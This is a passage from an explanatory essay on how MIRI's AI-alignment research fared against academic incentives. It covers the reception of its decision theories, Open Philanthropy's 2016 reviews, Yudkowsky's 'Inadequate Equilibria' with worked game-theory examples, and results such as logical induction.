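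He argued in his defence that proponents of causal decision theory (CDT) had the same gap and had hidden it behind mathematical notation. He said they assumed facts about what would happen if an agent acted differently, without explaining where those facts came from. Schwarz, however, says that CDT has fully precise formulations.

Both claims can be true, because a theory can specify exactly how to combine probabilities and leave the user to find them. Still, a CDT agent at least knows that she has to estimate what would happen if she pressed this button or took that box. People make such estimates every day, but they have no comparable practice in estimating what would follow if a piece of mathematics were different.

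According to Yudkowsky, the reader in that thread who wanted enough detail to look for flaws had already solved one of TDT's known problems. Yudkowsky had said that any competent philosopher who had read the right books could reconstruct the theory. The reader objected that if the theory was wrong, someone trying to reconstruct it would get stuck, not know whether the mistake was theirs or Yudkowsky's, and probably give up. Yudkowsky answered that his outline would take people as far as he had got himself.

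When the institute released the TDT manuscript in 2010, readers discussed it in the LessWrong thread *Open Thread September, Part 3*. One stopped reading in order after about 25 of its 111 pages, skipped to the section titled "The timeless decision procedure", and found an example instead of the formal statement they had hoped for. The text ended with a note that the manuscript was cut off, followed by a bibliography with a single entry. Another reader finished it and praised the prose and the explanations of difficult points, but found no formal advance on what the site's readers already knew. A third was disappointed by the lack of rigour. By June 2011 the institute had released a cleaner version with three pages of references.

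These readers liked Yudkowsky's work and had nothing to gain from defending academic philosophy, but they still asked for shorter exposition, formal statements and references. Their requests are therefore better evidence about the manuscript than a journal's rejection would have been. Schwarz made similar requests eight years later.

FDT eventually reached a leading journal in 2020, when the *Journal of Philosophy* published "Cheating Death in Damascus" by Soares and Ben Levinstein, an academic philosopher. In the story behind the title, a man learns that Death will come for him tomorrow in whichever city Death has predicted he will be. He can stay in Damascus or pay to travel to Aleppo. Under CDT, leaning towards either city gives him a reason to prefer the other. An FDT agent reasons that Death would have foreseen either choice, so he stays in Damascus and saves the fare.

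The paper's publication counts against the view that academic philosophers would not publish FDT because it was strange or came from MIRI. The paper starts from a puzzle that already troubled defenders of CDT, and Nozick and Parfit had won an audience for their problems in the same way. A professional philosopher's co-authorship presumably also helped, though it's impossible to tell how much of this was due to his skill and how much to his standing.

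### Open Philanthropy's reviews

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker run by Holden Karnofsky, commissioned its own reviews of MIRI's research. MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months for review, favouring work by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. The funder wanted to know what further recruits might contribute.

Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah did part of the reviewing as technical advisers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, who had written the paper on value learners and now worked for Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research plans. Outside reviewers did not see the fifth result, on "logical induction", because MIRI had not written it up and had asked for confidentiality.

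The funder then published the reviews of three papers as *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). It had asked the outside reviewers whether the work was new and correct, whether it built on the right literature, and how long someone else would need to produce similar results. It had asked the advisers whether the work addressed a real obstacle to safe AI. Both groups gave written answers without scores.

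The first paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, is about the Löbian obstacle, a program's difficulty in proving that its successor is trustworthy. Kurt Gödel proved that a sufficiently strong, consistent logical system can't prove its own consistency, so the program can't simply rely on proofs in its own system. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that avoids this problem for any fixed number of successors by assuming additional axioms about very large sets.

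The second paper is about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has checked. In classical probability theory, the chance that a particular digit of pi is 7 is either 0 or 1, because the digit is already determined. Someone who hasn't calculated it would sensibly say one in ten. MIRI's researchers defined a standard for such guesses and described an algorithm that eventually meets it. The third paper is about a forecaster who has to wait longer and longer to learn whether each forecast was right.

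| Paper | Outside reviewers on how hard it would be to match | Advisers on its promise for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that trust their successors | About 20 people had the background to start at once, and would need well under a year | "Fairly typical" and "less promising than usual" |
| Probabilities for mathematical statements | No estimate | Between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual" |
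| Forecasts with growing delays | An expert would need a month or two for a correct version; a good student would need a day or two | "Less promising than usual" or "no special claim to relevance" |

The reviewer of the first paper called it exceptionally well written and an important milestone, but noted that nobody had yet tried the method on a real self-updating program. Soares agreed in comments that Open Philanthropy also published. He said that Kumar was leading a project to try this and that it was going slowly.

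The reviewers were less positive about the second paper. One pointed out that the algorithm was hopelessly slow, and that a user who stopped it early would not know how close the answer was. This reviewer had looked quickly at two or three other MIRI papers and had the same reaction, writing that the researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The other reviewer was not very impressed but thought the importance of the result was largely subjective.

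One reviewer of the third paper found several mistakes in the proof of the main result, which were probably fixable with considerable effort. One of the two outside reviewers knew of no other paper on unbounded delays, but the other listed about ten related works and said that at least two of them already covered such delays.

Open Philanthropy called the work, apart from the first paper, "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Its advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision, and thought a supervised student would do considerably better. Universities routinely provide that supervision. The advisers also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if people built transformative AI with deep learning within 20 years.

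The funder recommended $500,000 for one year instead of $1.5 million a year for two years. It said it gave anything at all because it was unsure of its verdict, it valued MIRI's early writing on how to give AI the right goals, and MIRI's staff had put a lot of time into the review. MIRI (2016) announced the money as its largest grant to date.

### How far the reviews test the incentive explanation

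A rejection by a leading philosophy journal is weak evidence about a paper's quality, because such journals reject more than 95 percent of what they receive. The editors may also reject a paper because they think it is wrong, dull, unclear or unsuitable for their readers. Open Philanthropy asked about most of these things separately. Its reviewers did not have to ration journal space, and its staff already believed that AI risk was an outstanding cause. If academic incentives were the main reason for MIRI's lack of recognition, these reviewers should have been impressed more often than they were.

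The reviews also contain one piece of direct evidence for the incentive explanation. The academic who praised the first paper thought universities could train a few doctoral students a year with the necessary skills but were mostly using those resources for "more fashionable topics". This is the complaint about the choice of problem, made by someone inside the system.

Still, the professors had learned to judge research in the same profession whose judgement is in question. Several objected that MIRI's algorithms were too slow to use, which computer scientists usually care about, but MIRI was asking what is possible in principle. The advisers' doubts are harder to explain by academic training, because the advisers were judging relevance to safety and some had known MIRI's ideas for years. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was also the most optimistic. He may have understood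 the work better than the others, or people who already find such work promising may be more likely to keep thinking about it.

MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If that is right, the poor reviews are weak evidence against MIRI, but hardly anyone outside the institute could tell whether its research was going well, which is a serious problem for donors.

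A MIRI staff member later explained in an online discussion that the institute had picked the second and third papers for how they related to each other, rather than for their difficulty. They represented two simple approaches to the same problem that had turned out to be hard to combine, and working out why had led to logical induction. A reviewer who reads one paper at a time would find this connection hard to see. A sceptic in the discussion said they would have sent whatever looked best by academic standards. The staff member answered that a nonprofit is useful because it can favour work that universities do not reward, and that it would make no sense for MIRI to recreate the pressure to publish.

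The following year, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before, in large part because a respected machine learning researcher had reviewed the finished paper on logical induction very favourably. Its advisers remained doubtful on balance, but Open Philanthropy now thought MIRI's work had a reasonable chance of being extremely valuable. Since one review of one more paper did so much to change the decision, the 2016 reviews were a less reliable guide to MIRI's potential than the effort behind them might suggest.

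### What refereeing adds and costs

The simplest benefit of refereeing is that somebody may know the work has been done before. Schwarz supplied two predecessors of FDT, and the reviewer of the delays paper supplied a reading list. Similarly, a LessWrong reader recalled the doctoral thesis that had anticipated value learners, and concluded that in general, people should consider that academics may be working on a problem and that they themselves haven't looked before deciding that academics have neglected it.

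Stuart Armstrong's work on anthropic decision theory shows one of the drawbacks. Armstrong had an academic affiliation, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He studied how people should reason when their own existence or situation is part of the evidence. In a standard example, researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. Philosophers disagree about whether, on waking, she should think the probability of tails is 1/2 or 2/3.

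Armstrong asked what Sleeping Beauty should do rather than what she should believe. Suppose that at each waking she can buy a ticket for x dollars that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about her total winnings, she expects ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x, and should buy whenever x is below 2/3. If she cares about her average winnings per waking, she expects ½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x, and should buy whenever x is below 1/2. She can make either decision without settling the argument about probability.

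Armstrong had expected to publish the paper but knew it would be difficult, because it "didn't fit inside the right silos". Unlike Nozick, who had given his colleagues a new puzzle to solve, he was telling the many philosophers who work on anthropic probability that their question was meaningless. He admitted that he had not cited the work in probability and decision theory that might have supported him. Referees could reasonably have asked for those citations, but they could also have used their absence as an excuse to reject the paper.

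Wei Dai asked why experts in such a field should rely on referees. In the cryptography forums he had used, professors and hobbyists took each other seriously, and he thought a specialist could easily read the few papers that appeared each year. Someone replied that the need for referees depends on how many cranks a field attracts and how often newcomers repeat old ideas, but Dai thought cranks and repeated ideas were easy to spot.

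Writing for journals can also be so unpleasant that people give up. A contributor called cousin_it, who had proved some results in decision theory, said he hated every paragraph of the article he tried to write about them and thought journals demanded "fluff". Muehlhauser offered to help add it, though he said he would call it explanation and context. Dai worried about how academics would respond. He expected them either to ignore the ideas or to adopt them and drop the connection with AI risk.

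The argument came up again in 2023, when David Krueger, a machine learning academic, urged safety researchers outside universities to publish in his field's conferences. By his account, they replied that they could already talk to everyone they needed to, did not know how to write such papers, and had no time to learn. He concluded that funders should pay them only if they produced work that other researchers could follow. He also suggested, in what he called a cynical view, that not publishing protects researchers from more skilled competitors.

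The main objection was that pursuing publication would take time away from research. A researcher who worked on AI safety and neuroscience had written no refereed papers on the subject in two years of full-time work, and did not regret it. This researcher thought that getting results into a conference would cut the amount of research on some projects by half or more, and would do even more damage if it affected "the choice of what to work on in the first place". The institute had long made the same case against academic careers. If donors adopted Krueger's proposal, they would bring the incentive to publish into organisations set up to escape it.

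A contributor who wrote for both journals and forums thought researchers were doing the wrong calculation. The author does the work of writing a careful paper, but other people get most of the benefit, so authors will write too few of them. Researchers can also easily persuade themselves that they are making progress when a referee would quickly show that they were repeating earlier work or had not thought their ideas through.

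Another participant had shown LessWrong articles to people in machine learning. Some had never heard of the authors and assumed there was a reason for that. Others said the articles had so little code and mathematics that they could not even say the claims were wrong. Yudkowsky's reader had made the same complaint about TDT.

Several people recommended preprints as a compromise. A preprint requires most of the careful writing that a journal article does but receives less criticism. One contributor suggested also submitting the preprint to a journal, collecting the referees' comments, and only then deciding whether to finish the process. This would benefit the authors but not the referees, who are usually unpaid.

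## From complaint to a theory of failing institutions

Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* is about when an individual can expect to do better than experts and institutions. Most of the book concerns medicine, central banks and financial markets, and it treats academia as one failing system among several. MIRI's *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”* says part of the book's puzzle is how a society can "end up neglecting obvious low-hanging fruit", meaning large improvements that are easy to see and easy to make.

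### Efficient, exploitable and inadequate

Yudkowsky started from the stock market. He called a market efficient if you can't predict which way its prices will move on average. Prices can still jump when news arrives, but anyone who could foresee a rise would buy at once, and the buying would push the price up until no further rise was predictable. Efficiency depends on who is predicting, so a company's share price may be efficient for an ordinary saver but not for an insider who has seen next month's results.

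A mistake is exploitable if somebody can profit by correcting it. Some prices are plainly wrong but not exploitable. Investors put $41 million into Color Labs, a start-up for sharing photographs with people nearby. Users of a popular programmers' forum predicted that it would fail, and its team later sold itself to Apple for $7 million. The forum's users made nothing from being right, because nobody can bet against a private start-up as they can against a listed company. Optimists can likewise bid house prices too high, and a sceptic who owns no house in the area can only decline to buy.

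Outside markets, Yudkowsky asked whether people had already made the large, cheap improvements that somebody could see. If they had not, he called the system inadequate, whatever the reason. He wanted people to specify a price when they used the word. For example, medicine is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if no known way of doing so is going unused.

His own example was his wife's winter depression. The standard treatment, half an hour in front of a 10,000-lux lamp, had not helped her. He searched online for a couple of hours and found nobody who had tried much more light, so he put up about 130 bright LED bulbs around their home, and she recovered. A LessWrong reader replied that somebody had already tested the idea and written about it. Another reader thought research had stopped at 10,000 lux because the studies were expensive, and the companies that helped with them sold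 light boxes and had no interest in cheaper bulbs. One recovery is weak evidence for a treatment, and the earlier test shows that an outsider can easily mistake an incomplete search for a gap in knowledge.

If people could profit from an improvement, somebody would probably have made it already, so most inadequate systems are also hard to exploit. But whether a system can be exploited depends on what a person wants. As one reader noted, the founder of an unusually effective charity can expect to do more good per dollar than other charities do, but not to raise more money. The institute's supporters thought that a researcher could similarly make real progress on AI risk but could not turn it into an academic career.

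Another reader objected that "inadequate" needs a baseline. A murderer could save a life without spending anything by changing his mind, yet nobody would call civilisation inadequate because of one murder. And any society looks inadequate beside an imagined one full of cleverer people. Yudkowsky's definition avoids some of this problem when the benefit has a price, as with lives saved per dollar. In 2008 nobody could state such a price for research on AI risk, so it was much harder to show that its neglect counted as inadequacy.

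### Three causes of failure

Yudkowsky sorted the causes of inadequacy into three groups, and admitted that the sorting was somewhat arbitrary.

Sometimes the people who make a decision don't gain from making it well. Eliezer Yudkowsky's main example was the Bank of Japan, which, in his view and that of several prominent economists, held back the economy for years by creating too little money. Its governors got no bonus for growth. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (2017), illustrated their incentives with invented scores. A governor gets 10 points for a boom, whether his policy was conventional or unconventional. For a slump, he gets 0 if the policy was conventional, because he at least did the respectable thing, and minus 10 if it was unconventional.

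Suppose the conventional policy has a 40 percent chance of producing a boom, for an expected score of 4. If the unconventional policy has a probability p of producing one, its expected score is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10, so the governor will prefer it only if p is above 70 percent. He would turn down an unconventional policy with a 65 percent chance, although it would be much better for Japan. An academic is in the same position if her colleagues would forgive a failed conventional project but laugh at a failed strange one.

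Asymmetric information causes a different kind of failure. Someone knows what should change but can't convince the people who could change it, because someone who was wrong or lying would sound the same. Economists usually illustrate this with used cars. A good car is worth $10,000, but a buyer who fears a hidden fault will offer only $8,000. Some owners of good cars then refuse to sell, which makes the remaining cars worse on average and lowers offers further. Yudkowsky thought the same thing happens to warnings. So many people demand attention for some outrage that listeners can't tell which complaints are well founded, and many honest people stop trying. This could explain some of the early neglect of AI risk. A professor who got an email about dangerous superintelligence in 2005 had no quick way to tell it apart from emails from cranks.

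Yudkowsky put most weight on bad Nash equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody gains by changing their own behaviour alone, but the situation can still be bad for everybody. Craigslist, for example, is a crude website for classified advertisements. If a better site opened, sellers would stay away because it had no buyers, and buyers because it had no sellers. If they all moved together, they would all be better off and nobody would want to go back.

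Alexander had popularised this idea among many of the same readers in his essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). Moloch is a devouring god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, and Alexander used the name for outcomes that everybody hates but helps to bring about. One of his examples was academic science, where scientists might all agree that they should register studies in advance, use better statistics and give more credit to people who repeat experiments, but whoever went first would lose out to the others. Yudkowsky called his own discussion of the three causes "Moloch's Toolbox". His main addition was an attempt to work out when to expect such failures.

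Yudkowsky's longest example involves all three causes. Some babies can't digest food and must be fed through a vein. For decades American hospitals gave them a formula whose fat came from soybean oil, and many developed liver damage. In a trial he quoted, 18 of 49 babies on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of 42 on fish oil. The soybean group were earlier patients, so later improvements in general care may explain part of the difference. The fish-oil product was legal in Europe, but American doctors needed special permission to use it. Yudkowsky wrote that a doctor who ignored the rule would lose her job, and that a scientist who proposed a large, definitive trial would not get a grant. Most people who heard the warning about soybean oil had no way to judge it. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the fish-oil product in 2018, the year after the book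 came out.

Yudkowsky warned that it's easy to be cynical about institutions without evidence. Some parents drove for hours every month to buy the fish-oil formula from a hospital in Boston, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that the babies' deaths happened because parents don't care about them. Critics of academia should test their explanation in the same way. If career incentives caused the neglect of AI risk, academics with tenure should have taken up the subject more often than those without it.

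### Journals, grants and standing

Yudkowsky discussed academia in a dialogue between a visitor from a better-run world, an economist called Cecie, and Simplicio, a student who blames everything on stupid or wicked people. The visitor can't understand why nobody has run a large enough study of the formula. Cecie answers that scientists get credit for discoveries but hardly any for confirming them. The most prestigious journals won't publish mere replications, so scientists run many small studies with just enough subjects to give a statistically significant result.

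The visitor asks why anybody cares about those journals. Hiring committees care because the most impressive papers appear there, and scientists send their most impressive papers there because hiring committees care. If a committee gave equal weight to lesser journals, it would hire people with less prestige. If an editor required other scientists to confirm each result before publication, authors would take their best papers elsewhere. Nothing changes because each person is making a sensible choice given what everybody else does.

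The same lock-in helps keep journals expensive. Elsevier and a few other publishers acquired many of the best-known titles and raised their prices, although unpaid academics do the refereeing. In a few cases, a whole editorial board has resigned and started a new journal, and researchers in the field have followed. In 2012 Alyssa Vance listed high prices among her reasons for avoiding academic papers. Yudkowsky later explained why the prices last even though academics resent them too.

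The institute's supporters usually complained that academics prefer safe work. In her criticism of journals, Cecie says instead that academics care too much about discoveries and too little about checking them. The evidence from journals fits her criticism better, since Teplitskiy and colleagues found that editors favour novel papers.

Yudkowsky also built a small model of research grants. Suppose some academic is always willing to take on a project that yields two citations per day of work. Suppose also that grant-makers want only to do good and will fund anything that buys a year of healthy life for $100. Then a project that would save lives for almost nothing but earn few citations remains undone. But a single researcher who cares more about lives than citations can get the money and do it.

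If the grant-makers want prestige too, such as seeing their names in the newspapers next to Stephen Hawking's, the altruistic researcher can't find a funder, and an altruistic funder couldn't find a qualified researcher. Yudkowsky thought that one altruist in the right place can often overcome a single problem of this kind, but two problems together are much harder to overcome. He got the idea about prestige from Robin Hanson and adopted it only for the sake of the model. One reader complained that later in the chapter he seemed to treat it as established.

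If the model is right, persuading a few professors or a few funders would not be enough. MIRI had replaced both groups at once, with donors who did not want academic prestige and researchers who did not need citations.

Psychologists are a partial counterexample to Cecie's account. Large groups of them have repeated one another's experiments, and a reader of the book pointed out that they began this work in their spare time, before a major funder supported it. Cecie's account implies that each of them would have left the work to somebody else. Bad incentives evidently make such work rarer but don't prevent it.

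### Two researchers and a donor

An invented game shows how a field can stay empty even if everybody would be better off working in it. Two researchers each choose between an established field and a new one. The game is symmetric, so the table gives only one researcher's payoffs.

| Her choice | The other chooses the established field | The other chooses the new field |
|---|---|---|
| Established field | 2 | 2 |
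| New field | 0 | 3 |

Both researchers working in the established field is a Nash equilibrium, because one who left alone would have nobody to referee or cite her papers and would get 0. Both working in the new field is also an equilibrium, since the payoff for one who went back would fall from 3 to 2. Two researchers who start in the established field can therefore stay there for their whole careers, even if they both know the other equilibrium is better.

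If she thinks the other will choose the new field with probability q, her expected payoff is 3q from joining it and 2 from staying out. She will join only if q is above two thirds, so she stays out if she thinks the other is equally likely to join or stay out.

A donor now promises 2.5 to anybody who is alone in the new field.

| Her choice | The other chooses the established field | The other chooses the new field |
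|---|---|---|
| Established field | 2 | 2 |
| New field | 2.5 | 3 |

She now does better in the new field whatever the other researcher does. So does the other researcher, so the only equilibrium is for both to join. The donor then pays nothing, because neither of them is alone. Any promise above 2 would have the same effect. Even a promise of 1 would help, since she would then join if she thought the other was more likely than not to join. The institute's 2010 plan, in which outsiders would go first and academics would follow, depends on something like this.

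But the game assumes that the new field is worth 3 to each researcher once both are in it, which is the point in dispute. If the field leads nowhere and is worth only 1, the donor's money still attracts one researcher, who gets 2.5 instead of 2. The other does better to stay in her current field, where she gets 2 instead of 1, and the donor has to keep paying the first researcher.

At first, a donor can't easily tell which game he is in. News travels slowly in a real profession and people take years to change fields, so in either game he will be supporting a lone researcher whom others ignore. If nobody has joined after a long time, that is some evidence that the field is worth little to researchers, but the payoffs don't measure its value to the world. A field could save millions of lives and still be worth only 1 to the people in it if referees can't judge their work. The failure would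 then come from decision-makers who don't benefit, and the donor would have to keep paying for as long as the world needed the work.

A reader of the book suggested that academia's great prizes are already a partial remedy because, like famous start-up fortunes, they tempt people to act against their own interests. People say that the fastest way to win a Nobel Prize is to do something that everybody else in the field thinks impossible. In the game without a donor, a lone pioneer with a 1 percent chance of a great prize would have to value it at more than 200 to prefer the new field. Some people may value it that much or overestimate their chances, which would fit the finding by Foster and colleagues that prize winners had taken more risks than most. But a prize committee needs experts who can recognise the achievement, so prizes help someone who overturns the accepted view in an established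 field more than someone who starts a field with no experts in it.

### Which judgements the theory supports

Yudkowsky wrote the book partly against what he called modest epistemology, the view that one should rarely trust one's own reasoning over the judgement of experts or institutions. In the first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he gave the extreme case of Hal Finney, a software developer who proposed to follow majority opinion on most issues unless he found very good reasons not to. Hardly any academics worked on making advanced AI safe before 2015, and Yudkowsky asked whether he should have inferred from this that there was no useful work to do.

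The answer depends on how reliably academics take up useful problems. Suppose he first thought there was a 50 percent chance that useful work was possible. If academics take up 90 percent of useful problems and 5 percent of useless ones, their absence should lower his estimate to about 10 percent. If their incentives are so bad that they take up only 20 percent of useful problems, their absence should lower it only to about 46 percent.

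In the latter case, the lack of academic work is hardly any evidence that AI risk is a poor subject for research. The theory is therefore a reply to people who say that if the work were worth doing, somebody would already be doing it, but it isn't a reason to think the work is worth doing.

Yudkowsky made a similar distinction about Japan. He claimed only to have read economists' blogs and decided which economists to believe, not to have discovered the central bank's mistake himself. When the bank began creating much more money in 2013, the economy grew by 2.3 percent after a period of decline, and he took this as confirmation. It's weak confirmation, because the new government was also spending more at the time. He also acknowledged that a defender of modesty would see nothing bold in an opinion shared by Nobel laureates.

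He wrote that picking the right side in an existing dispute between experts takes "far less work" than making an original contribution "to any field that is remotely healthy". He compared it to guessing which of four runners will win a fifty-kilometre race, rather than winning the race oneself. A commenter on Aaronson's review likened the claim to most computer scientists' belief that solutions can be much harder to find than to check, and Aaronson agreed.

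Yudkowsky suggested that a person might get zero to two chances in a lifetime to improve substantially on civilisation's knowledge through years of work. About once a year, she might combine other people's unorthodox ideas into something that works better for her than the standard advice. She could take sides in expert disputes much more often. He thought a few people might make up to ten major improvements, but that anybody who claimed more was a crackpot.

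These rates are guesses, but they matter for MIRI because it made claims of both kinds. Its supporters mostly had to take sides to believe that AI risk was serious, since the statistician I. J. Good and later Bostrom had made much of the argument. Its researchers had to do original work to solve the technical problem, which Yudkowsky thought people rarely manage. Accepting everything he says about failing institutions therefore gives no extra reason to expect MIRI's mathematics to be good.

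Yudkowsky could reply that AI safety was not a "remotely healthy" field, since almost nobody worked in it. In a comparison with computer security, he said that most lines of code contain nothing an attacker can use, except in really bad code that nobody has checked for security. A newcomer to a neglected subject might likewise find something quickly, but hardly anybody could tell him if he had failed. And much of MIRI's research was in decision theory and logic, where professionals had worked for decades. Yudkowsky counted his work on logical counterfactuals, suppositions that a piece of mathematics had come out differently, among his few major contributions to an existing academic field, though he said others soon improved on it. This fits the rate he gave, but an institute can't plan its research on the assumption that its staff will keep making such contributions.

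### Obstinate individuals

Aaronson called the book "a little gem" but wondered how often one needs its explanations. He estimated that in about two thirds of his own struggles with bureaucracies, the cause was one identifiable "empty skull", a person who could have solved the problem without making anyone worse off and chose not to. He did not think he or his friends would have been as obstinate in the same job.

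Several readers defended Yudkowsky's account. Some doubted that the official could have helped with no effort or risk, especially if he stood to gain nothing by it. One suggested it might have taken fifteen minutes of work, or carried a small risk of having to explain the decision to a superior. The same reader said that if one stupid or lazy person can break a system, somebody eventually will, so one may as well blame the system. Another thought Aaronson was talking about offices that carry out decisions, while Yudkowsky was mostly interested in how societies produce knowledge.

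The argument about hidden costs is the weakest of these, because one can find a small cost in almost any decision and then attribute the outcome to incentives. Even if Aaronson is right about bureaucracies, his explanation doesn't fit AI risk. Hundreds of departments and many funders could have taken up the subject, and no single person could have stopped them all. But most academics and funders could have ignored it because they honestly thought it unpromising, which has nothing to do with incentives.

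### The inside view and the outside view

Alexander's *Book Review* quotes Robin Hanson calling the book "really two separate books, tied perhaps by a mood affiliation". The first is about why institutions fail, and the second argues against modest epistemology. If Hanson is right that little connects them, the examples in the first do not support the second. A person could accept that American medicine and academic publishing are as bad as Yudkowsky says and still doubt that he would do better. The same doubt applies to the fourth premise of the case against academia, that an outside group would do better.

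Alexander thought the two parts had more to do with each other, because how far to trust an institution depends on how likely it is to fail. But the second part disappointed him. He described it as a choice between the inside view, weighing the evidence about the question itself, and the outside view, asking how often people in the same position turn out to be right. He gave the example of his father, who used to go to sales presentations for holiday time-shares and came out convinced every time. The family reminded him that everybody who bought one regretted it, and he never bought one.

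Yudkowsky had written that he would take modesty more seriously if he saw modest people accomplish great things. Alexander replied that modesty is meant to stop people from harming themselves, so its successes would be mistakes that people avoided, such as buying time-shares. He also didn't accept Yudkowsky's suggestion that people appeal to the outside view largely to keep others in their place. If a man who has never taken a mathematics class claims to have solved a famous problem, one can doubt him simply because such claims are nearly always wrong.

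Alexander agreed with Yudkowsky that people can take the outside view too far. About half of Americans believe in creation, so someone who applied the outside view crudely would conclude that she had an even chance of being wrong about evolution. Yudkowsky advised spending most of one's time on the question itself, less on who is reliable, and hardly any on whether one can judge reliability. Alexander thought this might suit the people likely to read Yudkowsky's book. But he compared it to a book that tells everybody to buy lots of stocks and comes in a package addressed only to Warren Buffett. The advice is good for the intended reader, but other readers can't tell that it isn't meant for them.

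The outside view was not encouraging for the Singularity Institute, because most small groups that claim to have found a huge problem that the professions have overlooked are wrong. But a wealthy donor who supports a few researchers loses little if they are wrong, so the donor can think the group is probably mistaken and still fund it, provided that its work is harmless. The outside view is a better argument against staking a whole career on the group being right.

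### Turning the suspicion on the author

An early commenter on Aaronson's review complained that Yudkowsky sees how bad incentives blind other people but never suspects himself. The commenter wrote that Yudkowsky plays the alien visitor who wants only to know the truth. Aaronson answered that many people see themselves this way, and that the interesting ones are usually right about it in at least a few cases, which is enough to make them worth hearing. Another commenter found this an odd complaint about a book on how far to trust one's own reasoning.

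Yudkowsky reports his own mistakes. He once bet $25 at even odds that physicists would not discover the Higgs boson, after experiments had ruled out 90 percent of its possible mass range. He had been reading attacks on string theory and had concluded that theoretical physics might not be sound enough to predict a new kind of particle. He lost the bet and became more willing to believe physicists about dark matter. His general distrust of the field had misled him about a specific claim that physicists had good reason to make. He had also wrongly endorsed an unorthodox theory of obesity, and a friend had won money from him by betting on faster progress in AI than he expected.

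But these were errors of judgement, and the commenter had asked about incentives. Yudkowsky's salary, his reputation and many of his friendships depended on AI risk being a serious problem that universities could not handle. He says much less about how someone in that position might deceive himself. This doesn't make him wrong, but he would probably have raised the point about a professor in the same position.

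### Donors and admirers

Yudkowsky recalled visiting people in Europe who worked on existential risk. Several of them asked why he and his colleagues thought they could do better than academia. He answered that individual donors funded MIRI, so its researchers could avoid "publish or perish" and work on long projects if they accepted not competing for space in the best journals. He felt his listeners thought he was saying that MIRI's staff were better people than professors, when he was only comparing incentives.

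He was right to separate the two claims, but a group can have different incentives without having better ones. A LessWrong reader who was sceptical of MIRI argued that academics complain about universities because they want them to be better, and that universities are still the best places available for long-term research. People who judge academic grant applications know roughly as much as the applicants, while donors to an institute that relies on the public know less than its researchers and judge more superficially. The reader also thought that MIRI's small team had too little contact with other researchers and settled too early on one set of approaches.

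A defender of MIRI conceded that funders who understand less are worse, all else being equal. But universities had supported very little work on the subject. Hanson, a professor who had written about the future of AI for years, had reported receiving no research support for any of his work on the future until Open Philanthropy funded him in 2016. The defender added that MIRI took ideas from researchers elsewhere, including Christiano, Armstrong and Dai, and that its staff disagreed among themselves about what was most promising.

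Yudkowsky's three causes can also explain how an institute outside academia might fail. Its staff choose the research, but the people who would benefit from good choices mostly live in the future and can't complain. Donors can't easily tell good technical work from bad (even Open Philanthropy was unsure how to judge MIRI's), so they may give to whoever writes most persuasively. The institute could also get stuck in a bad equilibrium. If its researchers all want the respect of the same few people, and donors follow those people's advice, a researcher who thinks the main approach is hopeless loses standing and money by saying so.

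Nobody has measured how strong these pressures were at MIRI, so they don't show that MIRI was worse than a university department. But an institute doesn't escape bad incentives merely by leaving academia. Universities tend to neglect work that referees can't check, while donor-funded groups tend to neglect work that can't hold a donor's interest. Each may support subjects that the other neglects, which is a reason to fund research in both.

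## How MIRI and the universities fared

The case against academia implied that universities would ignore AI risk or take up only the parts that suited their existing methods, and that an institute outside academia would make progress on the rest. Both predictions can now be checked against the record, though not cleanly, because MIRI and the universities shared people, ideas and donors throughout.

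### MIRI's mathematics

In 2014 MIRI published its first research agenda, on what it called agent foundations. By then researchers mostly spoke of "alignment" instead of "Friendly AI", meaning the problem of making an AI pursue goals that are good for people. *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the agenda's claim that there was "theoretical research which can be done today" to make later systems easier to align.

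Standard theory treats an agent like someone playing a video game, who sits outside the game, watches the screen and presses buttons. A real AI is part of the world it reasons about and much smaller than it. It may have to reason about itself, and its parts may work against one another. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, said the aim of studying these problems was "deconfusion", meaning being able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. He said that solving them would not directly tell anyone how to build a safe AI.

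The best-known result is logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been checked. It treats each probability as a price in a market where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The traders are computer programs that must choose their trades reasonably quickly. The prices are good enough if no such program can increase its winnings without limit while risking only a limited sum.

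Suppose the market charges 20 cents for a share that pays $1 if a given digit of pi is a 7, and offers such shares for an endless list of digits that nobody has calculated. About one in ten of these digits is a 7, so a program that kept selling the shares would gain about 10 cents on each. The prices therefore have to settle near 10 cents unless there is a quick way to predict the digits. MIRI's researchers proved that a single algorithm, though far too slow to use, can set prices that satisfy the standard against every such trader.

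Another result concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The players here are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Both cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, which also lies behind the Löbian obstacle. The theorem says that if a logical system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can prove S. Here, S is "both programs cooperate". If S is provable, each program will find the proof and cooperate, which makes S true. By the theorem, S is therefore provable, so both programs cooperate.

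All four participants in the institute's first workshop co-authored that result. Andrew Critch later extended it to programs that search only for proofs of limited length, as real computers must. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published his paper in 2019, and MIRI announced it in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020). An academic conference on reasoning and knowledge accepted a short version of the logical induction paper in 2017.

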